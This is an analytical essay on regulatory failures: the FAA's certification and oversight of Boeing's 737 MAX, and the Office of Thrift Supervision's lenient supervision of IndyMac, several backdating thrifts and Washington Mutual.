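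The 737 MAX's approved design included, as standard, an AOA Disagree alert, which warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. But the software activated the alert only on aircraft with a separate, optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. By the time of the Lion Air crash that October, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with alerts that did not work.

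The angle-of-attack disagree alert was not safety-critical, and FAA regulations did not require it. But once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install a working one on every MAX, as the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the House transportation committee in 2019. Boeing told the FAA about the fault in the alert after the Lion Air crash, some 14 months after finding it. When committee staff published their report in September 2020, they knew of no action that the FAA had taken against Boeing over the fault.

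### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX programme's general manager, both said they knew about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant issue.

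The figures measure what representatives perceived, not how often pressure changed a finding. Still, a sizeable minority of the people acting for the FAA thought their employer might punish them for complaining. The FAA already had cause for concern. In December 2015 it had settled a group of enforcement cases with Boeing for an initial $12 million. Its investigators had found that some employees who should have represented the FAA were representing Boeing instead, and the settlement stipulated that the two most senior people in the unit "will not advocate" for the company.

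In a February 2016 email, one representative wrote that some Boeing groups sent the FAA detailed test plans and others sent none, so there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". The representative called it a crisis of confidence in what the representatives themselves were approving.

### Managers who overruled their specialists

The FAA's specialists found some problems themselves, but their managers sided with Boeing. The clearest case on the MAX concerned the rudder cable. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the hydraulic lines that moved the control surfaces. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise the danger from engine fragments, and in 1997 the agency warned Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would reopen the question of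 how well its flight controls were protected.

When Boeing fitted new engines, FAA managers offered it a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree. The FAA convened a review board, which set up an expert panel. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' method fell below the minimum level of safety the rule required, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, including 13 technical experts and four managers.

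Two more cases involve Boeing's 787. In late 2018 Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that helped protect part of the aircraft's fuel-carrying wing from lightning, and FAA managers accepted the change against their specialists' advice. The earlier case concerned the aircraft's lithium batteries. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who had also sat on the rudder review board, testified that an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel box. Managers did not back the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which rejected it. After batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the type and then required a steel box.

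House staff accepted that managers may lawfully overrule specialists, but criticized them for giving no substantive answer to so many objections about the rudder cable. A draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, finished in February 2020, suggests that the problem was wider. In the certification branch, 56% of respondents thought external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been the most likely to respond. But 71% of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety, so they mainly distrusted people higher up, as staff had in the office that oversaw Southwest.

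### Between the two crashes

Until the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA could plausibly blame Boeing's omissions for its own failure to see the danger of MCAS, but that defence quickly weakened. In November the FAA issued an emergency directive to MAX operators, after officials had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them asked about it.

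In December Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The same month FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. The lifetime estimate implies a much smaller risk during the months needed for a repair, which makes the FAA's decision easier to understand, but the estimate was too high for the decision to be defensible.

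The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. It had certified the design and had been studying its main flaw for months, yet China, the European Union and Canada, which had relied on its judgement, grounded the plane first.

Bahrami, by then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House staff in December 2019 that he did not recall a conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the crashes. Emails show him arranging a call in January 2019 about Lion Air with the Boeing executive who ran the company's delegated unit, but House staff could not confirm that the call took place. Bahrami also said he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate of 15 crashes.

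### Capture, procedure or deceit

House staff called the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing "the pernicious result of regulatory capture", but their evidence for this is mixed. FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own specialists, but in disputes about rudder cables, lightning and batteries. No FAA specialist seems to have warned managers about the redesigned MCAS, because those who might have objected did not know about it. House staff also blamed the scale of delegation on the FAA's shortage of people, which suggests a lack of capacity rather than capture.

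The case for capture is stronger for the delegation policy itself. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence that industry acted to shift policy, and a Boeing adviser co-chaired the committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. Bahrami, the other co-chair, later left the FAA for a trade group that advocated for Boeing and then returned, as Brookings noted. But Congress had ordered the FAA to consult industry, and nobody has shown that Bahrami's career move influenced a particular decision. The FAA's leniency after the Lion Air crash is also hard to attribute to ignorance, since by then the agency knew how the software worked and that Boeing had kept quiet about the inoperative alert.

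In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It also found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old model, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. The auditors concluded that the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Disciplining individuals will not fix a process that everyone can follow while the regulator still doesn't know what it is approving.

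In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over the same events, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged, and in return prosecutors deferred the case. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the deal by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit ruling on a challenge by victims' families, recounts the history of the case.

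A trial then looked possible, but in May 2025 Boeing and the Justice Department signed an agreement not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025), and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026), but held that he had no authority to reject it. The appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear it, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

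Forkner was the only person prosecutors tried over the MAX, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The finding of deceit therefore rests on an admission Boeing made in a deal to avoid prosecution, and no jury has tested it. If true, the admission helps explain why the FAA's training specialists agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. It doesn't explain why the FAA delegated the software's safety documents, why its test pilots did not tell their colleagues about the redesign, or why it kept the MAX flying after December 2018.

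### The 2020 law and the 2024 audit

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which has several provisions that address particular failures on the MAX. The FAA itself must now approve each member of a company's unit and assign safety advisers who deal with the members directly, which reverses part of the 2005 change. It may not delegate work on a safety-critical feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will respond. Had that rule applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption that Boeing's own test contradicted. Manufacturers must also give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that act without a pilot's command, a duty they did not have before. The act also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

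The FAA was slow to put the law into practice. When the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff published the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the FAA had missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, and was again investigating undue pressure inside Boeing's certification unit. The report drew on accounts from seven engineers and managers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE. Richard Kucera, a former GE engineer, described a similar conflict at GE, where he had to prepare engines to pass certain tests while also conducting those tests for the FAA.

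In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, about two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was already auditing the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. It published its findings that October in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024).

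The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54. But inspectors mostly chose what to check based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the first weekday shift, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involved more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full list of the ones its inspectors had checked. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts had produced work that needed redoing, but inspectors did not ask for it when they rated the risks at the 787 plant.

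The auditors found that the FAA had written guidance for reporting undue pressure but had not required Boeing to give enough detail about the allegations. Changes to the FAA's review process had also delayed the resolution of these allegations. FAA managers once began a request to expand the Boeing unit's authority, unaware that the agency was investigating allegations of undue pressure there. The same kind of lapse occurred in 2016, when one FAA office knew about the MCAS redesign and another approved a manual that omitted MCAS.

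### Handing back the certificates

The auditors also found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. Unlike a type certificate, which approves a design, an airworthiness certificate is issued for each aircraft at the end of production and confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. Boeing kept its wider authorisation throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025.

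The FAA returned this authority to Boeing in two stages. The FAA (2025) said that from 29 September 2025 it and Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks, leaving inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) authorized Boeing to issue certificates for all aircraft of both types again, effective on the 20th. It said it had found over eight months that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

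Alternating the weeks was a sensible way to get a comparison, and better than the absence of criteria that the auditors had criticised. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, so their conduct during the trial may not predict their conduct afterwards. The FAA announced the result without giving figures or a threshold for withdrawing the authority again. It also based the decision on the quality of the aircraft, which can be good even when representatives feel unable to report pressure.

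Better inspection of finished aircraft would not have caught the MCAS flaw either, because the flaw was in the design and any aircraft built to that design had it. The AOA Disagree alert did not work because the delivered aircraft did not match a correct design, which is the kind of discrepancy a check on each aircraft should catch.

The FAA has become more closely involved in approving designs. On 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7, another version of the aircraft. It had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and assumptions about human behaviour, and had required changes to the flight-control software. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations to the FAA from 2021 are still open. One is to update its rule on adding new technology to existing models. The other is to keep formal records of approvals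 by the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual.

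## IndyMac and the capital report its regulator let it backdate

On 9 May 2008 a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) allowed IndyMac Bank, a mortgage lender in Pasadena, California, to report money that arrived that day as if the bank had held it on 31 March. This kept IndyMac in the top category for financial strength. Nine weeks later the bank failed, at an estimated cost of $10.7 billion to the fund that insures American bank deposits. Boeing had kept facts about the 737 MAX from most of the FAA, but the OTS knew IndyMac's report was wrong because one of its directors had approved the false date.

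### The report and the 10% threshold

The OTS was a Treasury bureau that supervised thrifts, banks that specialise in home loans, and drew its income from the fees they paid. Each thrift had to send the OTS a quarterly Thrift Financial Report on its operations and condition that followed generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American accounting rules.

The total risk-based capital ratio was the most important figure for IndyMac. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left after the bank paid everyone else, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The ratio divides capital by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $10 billion of risk-weighted assets and $990 million of capital has a ratio of 9.9%, and another $10 million of capital raises it to 10%.

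A bank needed at least 10% to be "well-capitalized", the highest of five legal categories. Between 8% and 10%, it was normally "adequately capitalized" and needed a waiver from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures accounts against bank failure, to take brokered deposits. Brokers collect this money from investors and place it wherever rates are high, in sums small enough for the insurance to cover. A bank below 10% also could not offer interest well above the normal rates in its market. These restrictions applied automatically. Congress had created the categories so that regulators would act on a weakening bank before its losses grew.

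The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) reports that IndyMac grew from about $5 billion in assets in 2000 to more than $30 billion by making mortgages, often without verifying borrowers' incomes, and selling them. In late 2007 the buyers disappeared, leaving IndyMac with $10.7 billion of loans it had meant to sell. It had only 33 branches to bring in ordinary savings, and between August 2007 and March 2008 its brokered deposits rose from about $1.5 billion to $6.9 billion.

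### The call on 9 May

In April IndyMac filed a first-quarter report that put its capital ratio above 10%. Its outside auditor, Ernst & Young, then reviewed the quarter and proposed corrections that, together with earlier ones the bank had never recorded, took the ratio below 10%. Ernst & Young would not sign off on the quarter unless IndyMac accepted several of the corrections, and the bank needed the sign-off for a filing due at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, on 15 May.

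On 9 May IndyMac's chief executive and an Ernst & Young partner spoke by telephone with Darrel Dochow, who ran the OTS's western region. The chief executive asked whether the bank could count a payment from its holding company as March capital, and Dochow agreed. The holding company paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac dated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to be well-capitalized, to 31 March. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) reports some evidence that IndyMac had wanted to backdate the whole sum.

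Dochow obtained no documents to support the entry. Ernst & Young's staff said they had never seen a backdated capital payment and did not know the accounting rule that covered it. They accepted the entry only because the OTS had approved it. IndyMac then amended its Thrift Financial Report. The $18 million equaled about 0.06% of the bank's assets.

IndyMac reported a ratio of 10.26% for 31 March. Without the $18 million, and with Ernst & Young's corrections, it would have been below 10%. The loss review also gives a lower figure, 9.27%, which IndyMac disclosed in its SEC filing. This is what the ratio would have been if rating agencies' April downgrades of many mortgage securities had applied on 31 March. The inspector general's office thought that this disclosure alone gave the OTS grounds to move the bank down a category in May, but the OTS waited until 1 July.

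### Everyone who relied on the figure

The FDIC had the most to lose from a false ratio. On 10 May the OTS told it that IndyMac had an $18 million note receivable, a written promise of payment from its parent, which could count towards March capital. No such note existed. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* reported that, according to an FDIC spokesman, the agency discovered this only after the bank had closed. John Reich, the OTS's director, later suggested to the Treasury secretary that the FDIC had known about the $18 million and had not objected. But the FDIC had heard of it only because it asked why IndyMac's March filings were late, and it believed the note was real.

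The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in the Monitoring of IndyMac Bank* (2009) found that FDIC staff did not know the entry had spared IndyMac from needing a waiver. The bank kept ordering brokered deposits until 1 July. A lower capital category would also have reduced the value of the collateral behind its loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, the government-sponsored lenders that supplied about a third of its funding. Those lenders are repaid before the FDIC, so their lending to a failing bank can increase the insurance fund's losses.

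IndyMac was offering depositors some of the best interest rates in the country, which it could not have done with a capital ratio below 10%. ProPublica calculated that its uninsured deposits rose by a net $91 million between the end of March and the end of June, and that customers who joined in those months lost most of what they held above the $100,000 insurance limit. Reich told the Treasury secretary that outsiders who relied on capital reports risked making misinformed decisions, because many regulatory actions are secret.

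Reich also said that the backdating had not affected the outcome, and he was probably right about the failure itself. In April an FDIC model had estimated that IndyMac needed between $1 billion and $3 billion to survive, so $18 million could not have decided its fate. His argument that the bank was already giving up brokered deposits is weaker, because it was still ordering them in June. The false date took a decision away from the FDIC, which might have granted the waiver but would have had to consider the bank's true position first. The FDIC's inspector general thought the restrictions could have limited the cost of the failure. ProPublica put the cost of the delay to the FDIC and uninsured depositors in the tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the failure's $10.7 billion cost.

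The FDIC also received IndyMac's reports, and in theory it could have checked them itself. It had joined the OTS's examinations of the bank from 2001 to 2003, and in 2001 it had persuaded the OTS to lower the bank's rating from 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is worst. In 2004 an FDIC specialist asked to go back, writing that the OTS had "requested and begged" for help. The FDIC's regional director refused. Colleagues explained that the OTS by then rated the bank 2, which normally ruled out a joint examination, and that some people at the FDIC felt they were subsidising the OTS by lending it staff. FDIC examiners did not return until January 2008.

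Much of the FDIC's other protection depended on the OTS's opinion. The FDIC set insurance premiums largely by a bank's capital category and the rating its main regulator gave it, and IndyMac paid no premium from 2003 to 2006. The FDIC could take enforcement action against a bank that another agency supervised, but it had never done so, and it needed the approval of its own board, which included the director of the OTS.

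### Five more thrifts

The OTS found five other thrifts that had backdated payments from their parent companies. The inspector general's audit describes these thrifts without naming them, because they were still open.

| Thrift and OTS region | Payment received | Dated back to | What the OTS did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndyMac, West | 9 May 2008 | 31 March 2008 | Regional director approved it |
| Thrift 1, Southeast | 5 August 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Senior deputy director ordered it |
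| Thrift 2, Southeast | 29 July 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Told the thrift not to, then let the entry stand |
| Thrift 3, West | 23 July 2008 | 30 June 2008 | Found out in December, too late to require a correction |
| Thrift 4, Northeast | 11 January 2007 | 31 December 2006 | Examiners objected, but a manager accepted it |
| Thrift 5, Southeast | 17 October and 20 November 2007 | 30 September 2007 | Made the thrift restate its accounts |

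Thrift 1 is the worst case for the agency, because the idea came from its headquarters. On 4 August 2008 senior officials held a call with the Southeast office about the thrift, which had just made a quarterly loss. The senior deputy director told regional staff to have the thrift's parent pay in as close to a certain sum as possible and to count it as of 30 June. According to a regional official, the region's director warned that the thrift had no note or other document to justify this, and the senior deputy director said he would accept that. Regional staff then phoned the instruction to the thrift's chief executive. The thrift's capital was already above 10%, but in July the OTS had told it to hold 15%, and the false date brought it closer to that target.

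American Banker's *Treasury IG Faults OTS for Allowing Backdating* named the official as Scott Polakoff, who had since become the OTS's acting director, and reported that the thrift was believed to be BankUnited, of Florida. BankUnited failed the day the audit came out. Polakoff had gone on leave in March 2009 pending a Treasury review. He declined to comment, and Reich called his suspension a "travesty of justice".

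Thrift 2 shows why a bank might be desperate to stay above 10%. Its finance chief told examiners that reporting a lower category could set off a liquidity crisis and threaten the thrift's future. The same day, the OTS's regional accountant advised that the thrift could not count the payment without an enforceable note dated before the end of June. The thrift then wrote a note and backdated it.

Two of the thrifts did not need the false date. Thrift 3 would have been above 10% without the payment if it had not mistakenly treated some of its home loans as riskier than they were. Thrift 4 raised its ratio from 10.01% to 10.07%, although an examiner who had found other errors in its figures was unsure that it had reached 10% before the payment.

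### "Pieces of paper in a file"

OTS spokesman William Ruberry told American Banker that all of these entries would have been acceptable if the thrift had recorded a valid note. "We are talking about pieces of paper in a file," he said.

A note does matter under the accounting rule, Abstract 85-1, which an accounting standards group issued in 1985. When an owner gives a company a promise of money instead of cash, the company generally may not count the promise as an asset. The narrow exception is when strong evidence shows that the owner can pay and intends to do so within a reasonably short time. In January 2009 the OTS set out what this meant for thrifts. The parent must have signed the note before the quarter ended, the note must bind it to pay a stated amount by a stated date, and the cash must arrive before the thrift issues its accounts for that quarter.

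The note gives the thrift its right to the money. If IndyMac had held one on 31 March, it could have made its parent pay, and the $18 million would have belonged in the March report. Because it held none, the parent was free to spend its cash elsewhere. The parent did have about $18.3 million in the bank that day, which helps the OTS's case a little. But its board meant the May payment for the second quarter, and the inspector general, Eric Thorson, told the Senate Finance Committee in December 2008 that his office had found no sign of an earlier intention to pay, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac*.

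It is also hard to see how anyone could have written the note in March. The bank's first report put its capital ratio above 10%, and the size of the gap became clear only when Ernst & Young raised its corrections. Thrift 2's finance chief admitted the same difficulty, saying that nobody had known in June how much capital the thrift would need.

Ruberry's better argument was that the payments made the thrifts stronger. Kip Weissman, a banking lawyer, agreed that officials had been trying to bring in capital, though he thought they had done it the wrong way. But IndyMac would have been just as strong if it had reported the whole $50 million in its June accounts. The earlier date changed only its capital category in March. In PBS's *Report Unearths Regulatory Failures in IndyMac Case*, the analyst Karen Shaw Petrou compared the backdating to a customer asking the bank to count today's money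 towards January's balance.

The OTS also pointed out that the payments did not change the parent companies' published accounts. The inspector general's office replied that this is true of any payment from a parent to its subsidiary, and that regulators judge a thrift by its own report.

### Why the officials allowed it

OTS specialists knew the rule. Accountants in the Southeast and Northeast both gave the correct answer when examiners asked, and the chief accountant had insisted on the correction at Thrift 5. IndyMac's chief executive asked Dochow openly for the backdating, so IndyMac did not deceive him about the date. This leaves unexplained why OTS managers accepted figures that their own specialists would have rejected.

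Fear of harming the bank is the motive with the best evidence. In April 2008 the examiner in charge of IndyMac wanted to make the bank's poor earnings public but worried that formal action, which is public, would make it harder for the bank to raise money. A more senior regional official replied that this concern should not influence the decision. The OTS still took no action until June, and that month IndyMac was not on its list of problem thrifts.

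William Black, a former OTS lawyer, offered a less flattering explanation. He told the Los Angeles Times that the agency did not want to lose control of IndyMac to the FDIC. In December 2007 the OTS did ask the FDIC to scale back its team at the bank. But in 2004 the OTS had welcomed FDIC examiners and the FDIC had refused to send them, so a long-running turf war does not explain everything.

Dochow's history made the backdating look worse. In the late 1980s, as head of supervision at the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, then the thrift regulator, he rejected state officials' calls to close Lincoln Savings and Loan. Lincoln collapsed in 1989, in what the Los Angeles Times described as the largest bank failure until then. His superiors demoted him, but he later returned to a senior post. The episode suggests a habit of leniency towards struggling thrifts, though it is not evidence that IndyMac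 won him over.

Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the industry caused the leniency. IndyMac's chief executive asked for the backdating, but the OTS itself ordered backdating at Thrift 1, so lobbying by thrifts cannot explain both decisions. The regulator's wish to avoid the embarrassment of a failing bank explains both better. Gawadzinski similarly worried about how grounding Southwest's aircraft would reflect on the FAA.

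When IndyMac closed, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008) said the immediate cause was a run by depositors after Senator Charles Schumer published a letter questioning the bank's health. Depositors withdrew $1.55 billion in about two weeks, but the FDIC had already estimated in March that the bank needed at least $2 billion. Dochow told the inspector general's auditors that the letter had put off a potential investor, but the head of the investment firm told them it had not.

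### How the workpaper reached the Treasury

The backdating came to light because the bank's failure triggered a review by the Treasury's inspector general, which the law requires after a large loss to the insurance fund. Meanwhile, the SEC found a record of the 9 May call in Ernst & Young's workpapers. The firm had good reason to keep one, since the OTS's approval was its only basis for accepting the entry. The FDIC's inspector general passed the workpaper to the Treasury's inspector general.

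The record wrongly dated the payment to April, but interviews and bank statements confirmed the rest. In September 2008, when the auditors first asked about the entry, an OTS deputy director said he had been told that a note existed. In October he reported that there was none.

On 22 December Senator Charles Grassley released Thorson's letter about the backdating. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley comment on new findings of Treasury IG* (2008), he said the OTS's job was to "supervise these banks, not conspire with them". The OTS removed Dochow as regional director, and he retired early the next year.

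The OTS looked for other cases at the auditors' request. It found 241 amended reports from the year to September 2008 that changed a thrift's capital, and examined more closely the 82 that raised it. Because this search began with amended reports, it could easily have missed a thrift that backdated a payment in its original report, as Thrift 4 had done, so there may have been more than six cases.

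The inspector general's office recommended clearer instructions for examiners. The OTS instead promised staff training and an automatic check that would flag amended reports showing more capital, and the office accepted this. The check would have flagged IndyMac's amended report, but only to the OTS, whose regional director had already approved it.

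## Washington Mutual, Countrywide and Bear Stearns: firms that chose their supervisor

Before 2010 an American bank could change its federal supervisor by changing its charter, the licence under which it operated. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, supervised banks with national charters. Banks with state charters answered to their state and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which let IndyMac backdate a capital contribution, supervised federal thrifts and the companies that owned them. A bank could apply to become a thrift if it was willing to keep most of its assets in mortgage lending.

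The OTS had a stake in these choices because it depended on fees from thrifts, which came to $267.3 million in 2008. Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle thrift with more than $300 billion in assets, paid 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income between 2003 and 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). At the 2008 level, that is $32 million to $40 million a year. If WaMu had switched to a national charter, its fees would have gone to the OCC.

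### Countrywide moves to the OTS

In November 2006 Countrywide Financial, the country's biggest mortgage lender, said it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) described this as a win for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and a loss for the Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised the bank. It also reported that some people thought the OTS was more tolerant.

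Countrywide's bank became a thrift on 12 March 2007. National Mortgage News quoted Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chairman, as preferring "a single primary regulator" to two. National banks also had stricter capital guidelines than thrifts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). HousingWire, citing another publication, later reported that under its old regulators Countrywide had to take an immediate charge against its earnings when it eased the terms of an existing loan. Mozilo's reason may have been sincere, but the lighter rules may also have been part of the appeal.

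The OTS also sought new institutions to supervise. In the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report 2007* (2007), director John Reich named promoting the thrift charter as a major goal and mentioned a new information booth that staff took to banking conferences. A month after Countrywide came under OTS supervision, Reich told California bankers that the charter offered "a number of strategic advantages" (*Remarks of John M. Reich*, 2007). None of this broke any rule, because Congress had created several charters and let banks choose among them, but the agency was marketing its supervision to companies it might later have to discipline.

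### What the examiners found at Washington Mutual

In 2005 WaMu's managers began moving the business from ordinary fixed-rate home loans to riskier ones that they expected to earn far more. By the end of 2007, option adjustable-rate mortgages made up 47% of the home loans on its books. These let a borrower pay less than the interest due each month, and WaMu added the shortfall to the debt. The debt was growing in this way on 84% of these mortgages by value. WaMu accepted the borrower's stated income without proof on 73% of its option adjustable-rate mortgages.

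OTS examiners noticed the weak lending early and wrote about it every year.

| Examination | What OTS examiners reported | Overall rating (5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Poor checks on borrowers; a 29% error rate on loans from outside originators, against WaMu's own limit of 8% | 2 |
| 2004 | Checks still poor, partly because of a sales culture focused on market share | 2 |
| 2005 | Checks still poor, on an increasingly risky mix of loans | 2 |
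| 2006 and 2007 | Better checks overall, but poor ones on subprime loans; by 2007, 14 employees oversaw more than 34,000 brokers | 2 |
| 2008 | Managers had failed to control a risk that WaMu's own auditors had pointed out | 3, then 4 |

The examiners sent WaMu 545 findings between 2003 and 2008, 67 of them in the most serious class. They spent 31,521 hours on the examination that began in January 2007, up from 17,825 in 2003, so a shortage of staff doesn't explain what followed.

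A rating of 2 means a bank is fundamentally sound. Examiners told the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General that it would have been hard to mark WaMu down while it was making money and borrowers were paying. But under the OTS's guidance, profitable loans were not enough to justify a good rating. The OTS had also warned in its 2005 examination that the market was "masking potentially higher credit risk". WaMu made almost $618 billion of home loans from 2005 to 2007.

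The OTS also left WaMu to track what it had fixed. The bank logged each finding in its own system, and in 2006 it stopped marking which findings were repeats. The inspectors general reviewed eight status reports from that system and found examiners' signatures on only three. In 2007 the OTS introduced its own tracking system and used it for every thrift except WaMu. The FAA had a similar gap at Southwest, where inspectors had to spot repeat violations from memory.

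### A resolution the bank wrote for itself

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, published in April 2011, describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly asked WaMu for corrections that the bank promised but did not make, and took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions. The OTS never issued a formal order against WaMu over its lending, although it did issue one in October 2007 over the bank's controls against money laundering.

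When the OTS finally lowered WaMu's rating to 3 in February 2008, it asked the board to pass a resolution promising improvements, which WaMu's regulatory relations officer drafted. The resolution depended on selling the bank or raising $3 billion to $4 billion, and did not mention the lending problems that examiners had reported for years. Two managers in the OTS's western region objected that it required no specific corrections, but their director, Darrel Dochow, approved it anyway. Two months later, he allowed IndyMac to backdate a capital contribution.

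In June the OTS told WaMu that it would also require a memorandum of understanding, a stronger but still informal agreement. Emails show the bank's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, pressing for delay. On 4 August WaMu asked the OTS to drop a requirement that a consultant review the board's oversight, and the OTS agreed, although its examiners had repeatedly criticised the board. WaMu and the OTS signed the memorandum on 7 September, 18 days before the bank closed.

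The inspectors general thought firm action in 2006 or 2007 might have limited the losses, but they called it speculative to say it would have saved the bank.

### The FDIC asks to come in

As at IndyMac, the FDIC had legal power to examine WaMu and act against it, so it was formally a second recipient of reports. Until the end of 2004 it also filled that role in practice, because WaMu's parent company owned a smaller bank that the FDIC supervised alongside Washington State, and OTS examiners routinely worked with FDIC colleagues. On 1 January 2005 the parent merged the smaller bank into WaMu, which ended the state's examinations and the FDIC's automatic role.

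After that, the FDIC could keep one examiner assigned to WaMu but needed the OTS's permission to send more. Under a 2002 agreement between the banking agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk, meaning a rating of 3 or worse, too little capital, or signs of serious deterioration. The OTS set the rating and judged the signs. The inspectors general called the logic "circular" because the FDIC had to prove high risk to get the information it needed to measure risk.

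The FDIC asked every year from 2005:

- **2005:** The OTS agreed but kept the FDIC away from Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime affiliate, because it belonged to the parent company and not to the bank.
- **2006:** The OTS refused, partly on the ground that the FDIC had not disagreed with its findings. Two months later, after senior officials in Washington took up the dispute, it let the FDIC's assigned examiner work on site while the OTS team was there, with all requests going through the OTS.
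- **2007:** The OTS agreed but withheld the home loan files. FDIC staff wanted to see them because they doubted that the OTS had reviewed them properly.
- **2008:** The OTS agreed but complained that nine examiners were too many.

At a hearing in April 2010, Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, told OTS officials that about the only time they had shown backbone was when another agency moved onto their turf.

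The FDIC rated the risk WaMu posed to the insurance fund on its own scale, and it lowered the rating from B in 2003 to E, the worst grade, by mid-2008. The downgrades did not affect WaMu's premiums, which largely followed the OTS's rating, as IndyMac's had. WaMu paid nothing from 2003 to 2006. It then paid $51 million of the $216 million that the FDIC charged it, because a credit that Congress had given older contributors covered the rest.

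The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reported criticism of both the OTS and the FDIC, and the FDIC deserved some of it. Its examiners agreed with the OTS's rating of 2 until 2008, for the same reason the OTS gave it, which was that the loans were not yet losing money. So better access might not have led the FDIC to disagree in 2006. But the OTS limited the FDIC's review of the home loan files, which would have been the best evidence of bad loans before they defaulted.

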